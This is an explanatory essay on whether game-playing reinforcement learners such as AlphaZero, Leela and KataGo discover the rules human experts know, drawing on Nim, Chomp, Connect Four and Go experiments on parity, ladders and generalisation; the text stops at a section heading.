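# Do reinforcement learners that beat humans also discover the laws that human experts find?

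## What it would mean for a game-playing program to find a law

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. A program acts, receives a number called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that led to more reward. In board games the reward usually comes once, at the end, for winning. Since 2016, programs that learn largely this way have beaten the best human Go players, and later versions have beaten the strongest conventional programs for chess and shogi (Japanese chess). Human experts know regularities in these games, such as that a certain shape of stones is safe from capture or that a certain ending is a draw, and they can often explain why. Researchers disagree about whether the programs have found such regularities too or have found some other way to win.

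A law here means a compact rule that holds over a whole domain, including positions nobody has met before. A program may instead rely on a huge stock of habits, each good for familiar positions, which may fail in situations unlike those of its training, which researchers call out of distribution. Wins in ordinary games don't show which of the two a program has.

### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaGo was the first program to beat a professional at full-sized Go without a handicap. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes its two main parts. A policy network gives each possible move a probability, and a value network estimates who will win from a position. The policy network first trained on 30 million positions from an online Go server, learning to predict the human player's move. It did so correctly 57.0%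 of the time on positions it had not seen. It then played against earlier versions of itself, and the training made moves from won games more probable and moves from lost games less probable. The resulting network beat the version trained only on human moves in more than 80% of games.

Much the same value network could either memorise old games or learn something that carried over to new ones, depending on its training data. When the team trained it on complete human games, it memorised how those games had ended, with a mean squared error of 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. The team then trained it on 30 million positions from self-play (the program playing against itself), each from a different game, and the two errors were almost equal, at 0.226 and 0.234.

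AlphaGo used the two networks in a tree search, which tries out sequences of moves before choosing one. It beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016. On the famous move 37 of the second game against Lee, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals would hardly think of playing at that stage, and several commentators at first suspected a mistake. DeepMind later reported that the policy network, which had learned from human games, had put the chance of a human choosing that move at about one in ten thousand. The search chose it anyway, which is good evidence that the program had gone beyond its human examples but poor evidence that it had found a law, since the move could equally have come from a general principle about the centre of the board or from an excellent calculation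 about this particular position.

The next version, AlphaGo Zero, dropped the human games and learned only by playing against itself, starting from completely random play (Silver and Hassabis, 2017, *AlphaGo Zero*). AlphaZero then extended the method to chess and shogi, and was given only the rules of each game (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*).

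### The training loop

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero each use a single network that takes a position *s* and outputs a list of move probabilities **p** and a value *v*, the expected result of the game. Training repeats four steps.

1. The program searches. It runs many simulated lines of play from the current position (1,600 per move in AlphaGo Zero's first training run). At each point in a simulation it follows the move with the highest *Q* + *U*. *Q* is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move. *U* is a bonus proportional to *P*/(1 + *N*), where *P* is the network's probability for the move and *N* counts earlier visits. The search therefore starts with the moves that the network rates highly and drifts towards neglected ones as visits pile up. At each new position the network supplies a value, which the program feeds into the averages along the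 path.
2. The program moves. Visit counts from the search become a new set of move probabilities, **π**, and the program picks its move from these. It plays both sides in this way until the game ends with a result *z*: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss.
3. The network learns. The training procedure adjusts its weights θ to reduce the quantity (*z* − *v*)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + *c*‖θ‖². The first term pulls the value estimate towards the actual result, the second pulls the network's move probabilities towards those of the search, and the third keeps the weights small.
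4. The updated network goes back into the search, and new games begin.

The training loop improves play because the search usually finds much stronger moves than the network alone would choose, and the network learns to imitate those moves. According to the general theory in the paper *Simulation-based search*, a procedure that alternates between estimating the value of the current way of playing and improving on it will reach optimal play if it does so repeatedly for all states. AlphaZero cannot meet that condition in a large game because it trains only on the positions that its own play produces, and the guarantee does not cover the others.

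After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. In 1,000 games against Stockfish, then the champion chess program, AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6, though it examined only about 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million. *Learning to Play*, a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, credits AlphaZero as the first to show that a program can be both general and strong (*Learning to Play*, 2026). Only the algorithm was general, however. DeepMind trained a separate AlphaZero for each game, and nothing the chess player learned passed to the Go player.

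A claim about what AlphaGo Zero knows can be true of the program with search and false of its network alone, or the reverse, so it matters how much of the program's strength comes from each part. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, rates both players on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. AlphaGo Zero with search rated 5,185. Its network alone, playing its most probable move, rated 3,055. That is close to the 3,144 of the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, so the network is a strong player even without search. But taken literally, a gap of 2,130 points means that it would beat the full program about once in 200,000 games.

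### The law it has and the law it lacks

Two different things could count as the law of a game. One is a law of motion, a function *f*(*s*, *a*) that gives the position that follows when a player makes move *a* in position *s*. AlphaZero has this law from the start because the programmers supply it as the rules, so strong play cannot show that it discovered, for example, how a knight moves.

A law of winning specifies which positions are won. Silver and colleagues write the true outcome of a position under perfect play as *v*\*(*s*) and define it in one line. At the end of the game *v*\* is simply the result. Everywhere else

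*v*\*(*s*) = max over moves *a* of −*v*\*(*f*(*s*, *a*)),

with the minus sign because the opponent moves next. Nothing enters this definition except the rules, so in a sense whoever has the rules already has the answer. Working it out is another matter. With about 35 legal moves per turn and 80 turns, chess has something like 10¹²³ possible sequences, and Go, with about 250 moves and 150 turns, has something like 10³⁶⁰.

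A law of winning provides a short cut for working out who will win. In Nim, where players take counters from heaps, a little binary arithmetic on the heap sizes gives the winner, however long the game still has to run. Nobody has such a rule for the whole of chess or Go, and there may not be one. Players do have rules for parts of those games, and it would be unfair to expect a program to find more than that.

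Outside board games, learners don't start with the law of motion either, so both laws are unknown to them. A robot has to cope with friction and weight that no programmer specified exactly, and DeepMind's earlier programs for Atari video games received only the picture on the screen and the score.

### Four ways to tell

When someone claims that a program has found a law of winning, one can look for four things, which do not always occur together.

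In the most direct sense, a program has found a game's law if it chooses correctly in every legal position. In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) distinguish two levels of mastery. A champion gets the best possible result against any opponent from the normal starting position, while an expert chooses the best move in any legal position. This follows an older distinction in game theory between weakly solved games, where we know a winning or drawing strategy from the start, and strongly solved games, where we know the best move in every position. Zhou and Riis compare the champion to a fighter who is superb on open savanna and hopeless in the jungle, but can always choose where to fight.

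Their starker example is a game of Nim with one heap of two counters and a hundred heaps of one, in which whoever takes the last counter wins. The first player wins by removing the heap of two. This leaves an even number of single counters, which can only be taken one at a time, so the first player cannot go wrong and can be a champion by memorising one move. That move is no help if the heap of two is still there and an unknown number of single counters has gone. The right move is then to take one counter from the heap of two if the number of singles left is odd, and both if it is even. An expert therefore needs the parity rule, even though a champion can win without it. Zhou and Riis think it plausible that in some games only an expert could be a champion, because the opponent has too much control over which positions arise. They offer no proof, and it is not obvious which games those would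 be.

A strong chess program can miss a short forced mate. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program modeled on AlphaZero. In one of its games against Stockfish, a position arose in which White had a forced mate in five moves. Leela's policy network gave the correct rook move a probability of 16.5% and a different rook move 35.9%, and its search had not found the mate after examining more than a million positions. A conventional search would typically find it almost instantly.

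Expert play has two drawbacks as a test of whether a program has found a law. Judging the play requires knowing the right moves, and nobody knows them for most Go positions. A program could also play perfectly without finding any law, by looking up the best move for every position in a table. Chess programmers have built such tables for endings with few pieces, but a table like this would be useless on a board one square wider.

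That suggests testing a program by changing the task. The rule for Nim works for any number of heaps, so a program that has learned it should still play well when the game goes from seven heaps to eight. Likewise, a program that has learned how a video game works should cope when someone moves the player's paddle up the screen. Failure is informative only if the law still holds after the change and the program can still take the new situation as input. Success can also mislead, at least with programs like AlphaZero. Whoever changes the rules also gives the new rules to the search, so the program might recover by calculating afresh, without using anything its network learned.

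Researchers can also look inside the program. This is easy with older chess programs. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how Stockfish scored positions by adding up weighted, handcrafted features such as king safety and pawn structure. Anyone could find "king safety" in the code. AlphaZero's network has millions of unlabeled numbers, so researchers train a probe, a simple model that tries to detect a given concept from the network's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. An intervention is stronger evidence because the researcher changes the activity and checks whether the choice of move changes with it.

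The most demanding test is whether the program can produce a statement of the law that others can check or learn. Charles Bouton published the solution of Nim in 1901 with a proof, so readers could check it without relying on his record as a player. A program might pass a weaker version of the test if people who studied its moves did more than copy its openings and became better at positions that neither they nor the program had seen.

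### What human experts have

It would be a mistake to assume that human experts have fully mastered their games. Even grandmasters blunder, so no human is a chess expert by Zhou and Riis's definition.

Strong players rely on several kinds of knowledge, along with calculation. They have named concepts, such as the ladder in Go, a zigzag chase that can run across the whole board. They have proverbs, such as "six die, eight live" for a row of stones along the second line. (With seven, it depends on whose turn it is, and the numbers change in the corner.) They calculate move by move to find out whether a proverb holds in the current position. Occasionally they have a rule exact enough to prove. For example, a chess player can tell whether a king will catch a runaway pawn by picturing a square on the board and checking whether the king can step inside it. Much of the rest of what they know can't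 be put into words. According to *Learning to Play*, no scientist managed to write down heuristics that played Go well, although thousands of people played it well.

People understand chess partly by recognizing familiar arrangements of pieces. In *Perception in Chess* (1973), the psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon showed players a position for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. With positions from real games, a master replaced about sixteen pieces correctly and a beginner about four. When the pieces were scattered at random, the master's advantage disappeared. Chase and Simon concluded that masters see a board as a few groups of pieces they know from long practice. The experiment had only three players and measured memory, not the choice of moves. Still, it gives a reason not to dismiss a program as "just" matching patterns, because matching patterns is a large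 part of people's understanding of chess.

Sometimes the human patterns are better. Zhou and Riis give a position with a mate in two that any competent player sees at a glance. The queen sacrifices itself, an enemy piece has to capture it, and the knight mates. Leela's policy network gave the immediate knight move a probability of 60.7% and the queen sacrifice 16.0%. The search corrected this within fifteen positions, in less than a millisecond. Human players also have a name for the pattern, smothered mate, and a teacher can explain it in a minute with one diagram, including the conditions under which it fails.

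Silver and colleagues at DeepMind use human Go concepts to describe what AlphaGo Zero learned. They report that it progressed to a sophisticated understanding of life and death, capturing races, influence and territory, all from first principles. Their evidence is its games. After three hours of training, it captured stones greedily, like a beginner. By 19 hours, its games showed the fundamentals. During training it also played corner sequences that professionals use, and later came to prefer variations that were new to them. A person with those concepts might play this way, but the games don't establish that the network has the concepts. One reason for doubt is that AlphaGo Zero learned ladders only much later in training, although they are among the first things a human beginner learns. People find ladders easy because they can apply a simple rule, which is to follow the diagonal and see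 what it runs into. A learner that started from rules of that kind would be unlikely to learn ladders so late.

### Reward is enough, or superficial solutions

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) gave the most ambitious reading of the AlphaZero results in *Reward is enough*. They propose that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. In Go, their leading example, earlier researchers had treated openings, shape, tactics and endgames as separate problems with separate methods. AlphaZero had one goal, to win, and they argue that this led it to understand each ability more deeply and to integrate them all in a single player. They expect the same in richer worlds because, they argue, abilities "repeatedly demanded by its environment must ultimately be produced in the agent's behaviour".

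Silver and colleagues qualify their hypothesis. They do not guarantee how much experience an agent would need, and they accept that one can construct artificial environments in which learning fails. They define knowledge as information internal to the agent, for example in its parameters, so a table of memorised moves would count. By generalisation they mean coping with new states in one continuing stream of experience, rather than the more common meaning of transfer from one task to a separate one. An agent could therefore do everything they predict without ever producing a law in a form anyone else could use.

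In *Can reinforcement learning learn itself?*, Samuel Alexander objects that Silver and colleagues argue by induction. They go through a list of abilities, argue that reward is enough for each, and conclude that it is enough for all. Newtonian physics also had a long list of successes before anyone tried the experiments on which it fails. Alexander suggests that the list of abilities is missing the ability to design reinforcement learning agents, but he takes no side on whether reward could produce it.

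Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, had already drawn the opposite lesson from DeepMind's Atari programs. In *Deep Learning* (2018), he discusses a popular video in which a program playing Breakout, a game of knocking bricks out of a wall with a ball, supposedly realises that digging a tunnel through the wall is the best technique. Marcus argues that the program had no concept of a tunnel or a wall and had learned only "specific contingencies for particular scenarios", as tests with slightly altered versions of the game had shown. He calls the solutions of deep reinforcement learning "often extremely superficial". More generally, he thinks neural networks are good at interpolation, filling in between examples they have seen, and bad at extrapolation beyond them. People can learn an abstract rule from very little, and Marcus cites his own experiments in which seven-month-old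 infants did so in two minutes.

Marcus was writing about the methods of his day, and his main examples had neither the rules of the game nor a tree search. Applying his criticism to AlphaZero therefore requires further evidence. His criticism does lead to the testable prediction that a program will lose its skill when small changes take it outside its training conditions, even if the underlying law stays the same.

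Both views can be right about the same program. If a champion Go program can avoid the positions that require some piece of knowledge, it never needed that knowledge in its environment. The gap would not count against the view of Silver and colleagues, and Marcus would still be right that the program lacked the concept. Testing the two views against each other requires a task in which reward repeatedly depends on a law that people already know.

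## Nim, Chomp and Connect Four: games where the right move is known

Nim is a good game for testing whether a program has found a law, because its law fits in a sentence and anyone can check it. Two players start with several heaps of counters and take turns removing one or more from a single heap. Whoever takes the last counter wins. Laws of good play are harder to find for Chomp and Connect Four, but solvers can work out the best moves in both, so researchers can check a program's play there too.

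### The nim-sum

Bouton's 1901 solution is to write each heap's size in binary and add the numbers without carrying. Each digit of the result, called the nim-sum, is 1 if its column contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. Here is the calculation for heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, or [1,3,5,7,9] for short.

| Heap | 8s | 4s | 2s | 1s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
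| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Nim-sum | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The nim-sum is 1001 in binary, which is 9. The player to move wants to leave a nim-sum of zero. To find the move, the player adds the nim-sum to each heap in turn, again without carrying, and looks for a result smaller than the heap. Only the heap of 9 gives a smaller result, 0, so the winning move is to take all nine counters.

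If a player takes two counters from the heap of 7, the board becomes [1,3,5,5,9]. In binary addition without carrying, the two 5s cancel, and 1, 3 and 9 add up to 11. Adding 11 to 9 in the same way gives 2, so the only winning move is to take seven counters from the heap of 9, leaving 2.

This works because a player who has once left a nim-sum of zero can do so on every later turn. Any move from a board with sum zero changes one heap, which flips at least one digit in one column, so the sum is no longer zero. The other player can then always restore it to zero. The column with the leftmost 1 in the sum contains an odd number of 1s, so at least one heap has a 1 there. Nim-adding the sum to that heap makes the new sum zero. It also turns this 1 into a 0 and leaves every digit to its left unchanged, so the heap gets smaller and the player can reach the new size by removing counters. The counters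 eventually run out, and the empty board has a sum of zero, so the player who keeps leaving zero takes the last counter.

### Parity

Parity is whether a number is odd or even, and computing the nim-sum means checking it once for each column. This is easy for anyone who knows to check it, but hard to learn from examples, because a partial answer doesn't help. Suppose a player can see nineteen heaps out of twenty, and the hidden heap is equally likely to hold any number from 0 to 15. Whatever the nim-sum of the nineteen heaps, exactly one of the sixteen sizes brings the total to zero, so seeing those heaps doesn't help the player tell who is winning. In chess, a player who sees most of the board can usually make a decent guess.

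Zhou and Riis argue that this property makes Nim hard for neural networks. Training adjusts a network's weights in small steps that improve its answers. On random positions, a network that keeps track of nineteen heaps out of twenty does no better than one that ignores them all, so training doesn't reinforce partial progress towards the rule. Self-play also produces wrong labels, because it labels every position the eventual winner faced as won, even those that were lost until the opponent made a mistake. In earlier experiments by Zhou and Riis, networks trained with a modest share of wrong labels did no better than chance at determining the parity of moderately long strings.

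### AlphaZero's method on five, six and seven heaps

For their 2026 paper in *Machine Learning*, Zhou and Riis wrote their own version of AlphaZero's training loop. Their network was an LSTM, which reads its input one item at a time and carries a memory forward. In principle that suits parity, which only requires remembering one bit and flipping it. The network had a single layer with a hidden size of 128, which fed a policy output and a value output. Adding layers made training worse. The program ran 50 simulations per move with five heaps, 60 with six and 100 with seven. These games are tiny compared with chess. Starting from [1,3,5,7,9], only 3,840 positions are possible. Adding a heap of 11 raises the number to 46,080, and adding another of 13 raises it to 645,120.

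Zhou and Riis gave each version of the program an Elo rating from games against earlier versions. With five heaps the rating rose quickly, with six it rose more slowly, and with seven it stalled after about 420 rounds of training. They then compared the networks' outputs with the nim-sum. The value network predicted the right winner in about 90% of positions with five heaps, in over 60% with six, and in about half with seven. The move the policy network rated highest was far better than a random choice with five heaps and hardly better with seven.

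With five heaps, a network that always answered "win" would also score 90%, because only 384 of the 3,840 positions have a nim-sum of zero and the player to move is winning in all the others. With seven heaps, the player to move is winning in about 94% of positions, so a score near 50% on a fair sample is much worse than always answering "win". This is probably because self-play produces winners' and losers' positions in roughly equal numbers, and a network that has learned nothing from them outputs values near zero. The policy results are better evidence, because no single answer does well in every position.

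At the start of the five-heap game, the program's policy network gave a probability of 97.9% to the winning move, taking the whole heap of 9. In [1,3,5,5,9], which differs from the starting position by two counters, it gave 97.4% to a losing move, taking eight counters from the heap of 9. The same law determines the winning move in both positions. This closely matches Marcus's prediction that the skill would disappear after a small change to the situation.

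Search did not correct the mistake. The winning move, taking seven, received one visit in 64 simulations (1.56%) and about nine in more than four million (0.00021%). The search rarely tries a move to which the policy network gives a tiny probability, but a good result on the first visit would have led the search to try the move more often. The value network presumably misjudged the resulting board as well. It did correctly rate the policy network's four favourite moves as losing, but so would any network that always favours whoever moves next. Only 2,880 positions can arise from [1,3,5,5,9], counting the position itself, so a program that checked them one by one would have found the winning move long before four million simulations.

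The correct opening move is to remove the heap of 9. Once the program learns this move, boards that still have the full heap become rare in self-play, so learning how to play them rarely helps it win. The extreme case is the game with one heap of two and a hundred heaps of one, where one memorised move is enough to win.

With six heaps, the policy network gave a winning first move a probability of 92.8%. In the position [1,3,3,5,4,10], however, its top four moves all lost. It gave the top one a probability of only 47.4%, which made the mistake easier for the search to correct. The right move, taking all ten counters from the last heap, had 0.29% of the search's visits after 1,024 simulations, 53.7% after 65,536 and 99.1% after four million.

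With seven heaps, the program failed even on the starting position. The policy network spread its probability almost evenly over the legal moves, and the value network rated every resulting board close to zero. Two of the winning moves are to take seven from the heap of 11 and eleven from the heap of 13. After more than four million simulations, these two moves had received 1.15% and 0.65% of the visits. An even split over the 49 legal moves would have given each about 2%.

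In a statement from Queen Mary University of London, Riis concluded that "impressive performance alone is not proof that a system has learned the underlying principle". The five-heap program supports that well, but the seven-heap program is a poor example because it never performed impressively.

### Two controls

Zhou and Riis may simply have built a weak program. They ran two further experiments to find out whether the problem lay in the network, the training loop or the game.

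One experiment replaced the five-heap program's networks with lookup tables and kept everything else the same. The tables had a separate entry for each position, and each time the program met a position, it moved that entry slightly towards the search's result. The tables reached about 80% accuracy, which for choosing moves was roughly twice the policy network's accuracy. Self-play had therefore produced the right moves for most positions, but the network had failed to learn them.

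Zhou and Riis take this to show that the difficulty lies in learning parity with a neural network, which seems right for five heaps. But the winning method was a lookup table, which, like a chess endgame table, contains no law and can't generalise to positions it hasn't visited. It beat the neural network, which can generalise at least in principle, on a board small enough that the learner could visit every position.

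The other control changed the rules. One player could take counters only from the heaps of 1, 5 and 9, the other only from the heaps of 3 and 7, and a player with nothing left to take lost. The best plan is then to take one counter at a time, so that one's supply lasts as long as possible. The same network learned this within ten rounds of self-play. With the first player to move in the position [1,3,5,5,2], for example, it gave 93% of its probability to taking a single counter.

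This rules out a bug in the code or an unreadable encoding of the board. It is weaker evidence about parity, because the new game removes much more than parity. "Take one" is correct in every position, so the network needs almost no information from the board. A fairer comparison would be a game whose right move depends on all the heaps together, but more smoothly than parity does.

### A chess position that works like Nim

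Parity also matters in chess, mainly in endings where neither side wants to move. Zhou and Riis composed such an ending for Leela Chess Zero. On the right side of the board, whoever moves first loses. The left side behaves like a game of Nim with heaps of three and two, so White should push the c-pawn one square, which is equivalent to taking one counter from the heap of three. Leela's policy network gave this move a probability of 20.7% and gave a losing push of the a-pawn 50.4%.

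This time the rest of the program worked well. The value network gave White a 90.3% chance of winning after the correct push, and the search settled on that move after examining a few positions. Leela's network had 30 blocks with 384 filters each, so the example shows that a large, thoroughly trained policy network can get a very small parity problem wrong, but it is only one composed position.

### Chomp and Connect Four

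Chomp starts with a rectangle of squares, like a bar of chocolate, with poison in the top left corner. A player picks a square and removes it along with everything below it and to its right. Whoever has to take the poisoned square loses.

Nim and Chomp are impartial games, meaning that both players have the same moves available. Every position in such a game has a Grundy number, which is the smallest whole number, counting from 0, that does not belong to any position one move away. On a two-by-two Chomp board, if only the poison is left, the player to move has lost, and the number is 0. The poison plus one square can only turn into the poison alone, so its number is 1. An L of three squares can only turn into positions with the number 1, so its number is 0. The full board can turn into the L or into positions with the number 1, so its number is 2. As in Nim, a position is lost for the player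 to move exactly when its number is 0, so the winning move from the full board is to leave the L.

By the Sprague–Grundy theorem, every position in an impartial game behaves like a Nim heap of some size when combined with other games, and that size is the position's Grundy number. Zhou and Riis infer that the difficulty with Nim extends to impartial games generally. Riis is more careful in a later solo paper, *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games* (2024), where he notes that Grundy numbers can be very hard to compute in some games and that not every impartial game contains a hard parity problem.

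In Chomp, the first player can always win on a board of more than one square, but nobody has a general rule for finding the winning move. To prove that the first player can win, suppose the second player had a winning reply to every opening, including the removal of just the bottom right square. The first player could have opened with that reply, since it removes the bottom right square anyway, and reached the same winning position. This contradicts the assumption that the second player can always win. The proof doesn't show which opening wins, but a winning strategy is known for square boards. The first player takes the square diagonally next to the poison, which leaves an L with two equal arms, and then copies on one arm whatever the opponent does to the other.

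Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, trained programs on Chomp and Connect Four and compared their moves with those of exact solvers. In Connect Four, two players drop discs into a grid with seven columns and six rows, and the first to line up four discs wins. The first player can force a win, but only by starting in the middle column. A program whose moves always matched the solver's would play perfectly, but the solver works by search and contains no short rule to compare with what the program learned.

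In its logged games on 9×9 and 10×10 Chomp boards, the plain AlphaZero program played the copying strategy perfectly. It took the diagonal square and then mirrored every move its opponent made until the end. The program may have discovered symmetry, but it could also have memorised the positions, since only about a hundred are possible after that opening move on a 10×10 board.

Rectangles one square wider gave very different results. Kong and colleagues tested three versions of the program: the plain version, one that received the last three boards as input instead of one, and one that used the same self-play and search but was also penalized in training for disagreeing with the solver's best moves. The table gives the share of moves that matched the solver, in 60 games of self-play and in a few dozen positions reached by random moves.

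| Game | Test | Plain | Three boards as input | Solver-labelled moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chomp 9×10 | Full games | 60.9% | 48.3% | 94.8% |
| Chomp 9×10 | Random positions | 50.0% | 17.6% | 100% |
| Chomp 10×11 | Full games | 47.4% | 46.3% | 100% |
| Chomp 10×11 | Random positions | 40.0% | 28.6% | 82.9% |
| Connect Four | Full games | 78.5% | not tested | 84.9% |
| Connect Four | Random positions | 58.9% | not tested | 76.8% |

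On both rectangles, the plain program gave up a winning position with its first move in every game. The solver finds only one winning first move on the 10×11 board and two on the 9×10 board, so a program could easily miss them. Its moves consistently matched the solver's only near the end, when few squares were left. The program with solver labels played all 60 games on the 10×11 board without a mistake, and 34 games on the 9×10 board.

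In Connect Four, no version played a full game without a mistake, though the labels delayed the first mistake from about the second move of the game to about the sixth, on average. The solver ranks quick wins above slow ones and counts a slower win as a mismatch, so some of these "mistakes" only made a win slower.

The 10×11 results also suggest that the program had not found a rule for Chomp. It was perfect from the normal starting position but wrong in 6 of 35 random positions, as a champion that isn't an expert would be. The sample is too small to give a precise error rate, but a general rule for choosing the winning move would have worked in all 35 positions.

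No human knows the rule for rectangular Chomp, so the programs' failures there don't show that they missed something humans know. A person would also lose most of these games to the solver. The comparison with humans is fair for Nim and square Chomp, where people do know the rule.

### Can the network not hold the rule, or does training not lead to it?

A network might fail at Nim because no setting of its weights computes the nim-sum, or because such a setting exists but training doesn't find it. The two problems have different remedies, and which explanation the evidence so far supports depends on the size of the board.

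Riis proves that some networks cannot represent the rule for choosing the right move in Nim. The proof covers networks whose number of layers stays fixed as the board grows and whose weights and thresholds stay within a fixed range. In such a network, a small, bounded group of inputs is always enough to switch a unit on, so each unit amounts to a list of alternatives of the form "these few inputs, or those few inputs". Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that a fixed number of layers of this kind cannot compute parity (whether a count is odd or even) on arbitrarily long inputs without becoming enormous. In Nim with one heap of two and many heaps of one, the right move depends on whether the number of heaps of one is odd or even, so a network that always gave the right move would also be computing parity.

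The theorem doesn't cover seven heaps, because it concerns boards that grow without limit. It also doesn't apply, as Riis states explicitly, to ordinary networks such as the one Zhou and Riis trained, whose units can add up evidence from all their inputs. For small boards, there is direct evidence that a network can represent the rule. In *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games*, Garrido Merchán (2026) had a language model write every weight of a Nim network from the rules, with no training. The network chose correctly in every reachable position and needed no table of exceptions. A simple network can evidently play Nim when its weights are set using the nim-sum, but how a learner could find such weights without knowing the nim-sum remains an open question.

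Self-play might explain the failure, since it supplies noisy labels and a narrow range of positions. Riis removed self-play by generating a million positions with 20 heaps of up to 15 counters, labelling each with all its winning moves, and training a network with two hidden layers to predict them. The labels were perfect and the heaps were already in binary, which is half of Bouton's method. The network still found a winning move only about 8% of the time. Better data was not enough at this size, so either the network was too small to represent the rule or gradient training couldn't find it.

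He then gave a network with the same hidden layers the previous board as well as the current one. The previous board helps because a move changes only one heap, even though who wins at Nim depends only on the current position. Suppose a player has left [3,5,6], which has a nim-sum of zero, and the opponent reduces the 5 to a 4. The new nim-sum is 5 and 4 added in binary without carrying, which is 1. Even with twenty heaps, the player could find it by comparing the old and new sizes of one heap instead of adding up all twenty. The player then needs a move whose old and new heap sizes also have a nim-sum of 1, such as reducing the 3 to a 2.

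With two boards as input, the network got 20.9% of the test moves right after one pass through the training data, 53.8% after 23 passes and 99.998% by the 178th. It learned the rule in pieces. After 23 passes, 46,204 of its 46,206 wrong answers were off only in the lowest binary digit of the change. This is a single training run, but it is the clearest case here of a network learning what looks like part of a law.

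It is only part, though, because the trick works only if the earlier board had a nim-sum of zero, and Riis built the training data so that it always did. The trick doesn't help a player who begins from an arbitrary position. The network learned how to keep a win, which is enough for a champion who has already made the first winning move. Riis did not test whether self-play would discover the trick, leaving that for later work.

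Kong and colleagues tried the same idea with self-play on rectangular Chomp, giving the program three boards as input, and play got worse or stayed about the same. They point out that a move in Chomp removes a whole region, so the difference between two boards doesn't reduce to one small sum. The experiments also differed in the positions they used. In Riis's data the previous board was always a lost position for the opponent, while the Chomp programs began every game with a mistake, so they seldom had a win to keep. The two results don't contradict each other, but they show that Riis's method helps with Nim and can't be expected to work for impartial games in general.

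In Chomp, the network fell short mostly because of its training signal. On the 10×11 board it matched the solver in under half of its moves, but the same network matched it in all of them once its training included the solver's answers, so it had the capacity for good play. Kong and colleagues found a possible source of the bad signal in their games. In Connect Four, the plain program went on to win from 14.4% of the positions that were lost according to the solver, and self-play would wrongly label all of these as wins. In Chomp the figure was only 3% to 4%, so such labels can't fully explain the problem there. They say that other causes are possible, and that separating them would require varying the search budget and the network.

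Short training is one of those causes. The Chomp programs trained for ten rounds of 700 games, while AlphaGo's value network was trained on data from millions of games. Zhou and Riis used a small network and did not search widely over designs. They mention that their LSTM treats the order of the heaps as meaningful, although it doesn't matter in Nim, and that networks without this flaw might do better. These experiments don't show that AlphaZero's method is unable to learn Nim, and Zhou and Riis say they did not aim to prove this.

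The results count against a simple version of *Reward is enough*. To win at seven-heap Nim, a program has to get parity right again and again, and this one did not learn to. Silver and colleagues never said how much experience would be enough, so they can answer that the program needed more. That answer would be easier to accept if the program had still been improving slowly when training stopped, but its rating had stalled.

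Parity is also unusually hard to learn because, unlike in most tasks, knowing part of the rule gives no advantage that training can build on. A learner's failure at Nim is therefore weak evidence about whether it could find laws that reward partial progress, such as how a ball bounces. Nim does show that a learner can win often without finding the law, and that a network can be very confident about positions just outside those it knows.

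None of these experiments included the most direct test, training on some board sizes and playing on larger ones. Zhou and Riis's networks could not have been tested this way because they had one output for each legal move from the starting position (25 with five heaps, 36 with six and 49 with seven). The five-heap network therefore had no outputs for moves in a sixth heap. Riis recommends holding out some sizes and shapes for testing in future work on Chomp and other unsolved games.

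## Go positions that superhuman programs misjudge

Researchers can't check every move of a Go program as they can in Nim, but they can check its judgement of particular fights, because players can often prove that a group of stones is safe or that a chase will succeed. In some of these fights, programs far stronger than any human make mistakes that a beginner would avoid.

### Groups and liberties

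Players take turns placing stones on the crossings of a grid, usually 19 by 19, and try to surround territory. Stones of one colour connected along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A lone stone in the middle of the board has four liberties, and two touching stones have six. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes its stones.

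A group is safe for good if it encloses two separate empty points, called eyes. To capture it, the opponent would have to fill both eyes, but a stone placed in either one would have no liberties. Players call such a group alive, and they call a surrounded group dead if it can't make two eyes, even while its stones are still on the board. A group in trouble can sometimes escape by capturing some of the stones around it. The two sides race to fill each other's liberties, and a player who miscounts can lose a large group and the game.

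### Ladders

A ladder begins when an attacker leaves a stone with a single liberty. The defender extends onto that point, which gives the group two liberties. The attacker fills one of them, and the same situation repeats one step away diagonally. The result depends on what the chase runs into, so one distant detail can reverse it, as in Nim. If the chase reaches the edge of the board or more of the attacker's stones, the defender loses the whole group. If it reaches one of the defender's own stones, the group escapes and the attacker has a long line of weak stones to defend.

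*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) reports that AlphaGo Zero learned ladders late and that many other programs also have trouble with them. The mistakes are most common early in training and with little search, but they still occur when a program runs thousands of simulations per move. A ladder can last for dozens of moves, so a tree search that divides its effort among many parts of the board may never reach the end, even though each side has only one sensible move at each step.

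David Wu, the developer of the open-source program KataGo, solved the problem by writing ordinary code that works out the ladders and passes the results to KataGo's network as part of its input. He added code to count liberties, because programs occasionally failed to detect that a very large group was one move from capture. KataGo also had trouble with the Flying Dagger, a notoriously complicated corner opening, so Wu added a large collection of its variations to the training.

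KataGo's skill with ladders therefore shows that a developer who knows about a weakness can sometimes repair it with a few rules, but it is no evidence that self-play can discover how ladders work. Wang and colleagues point out that such repairs don't help with weaknesses nobody has noticed.

### An opponent trained to beat one program

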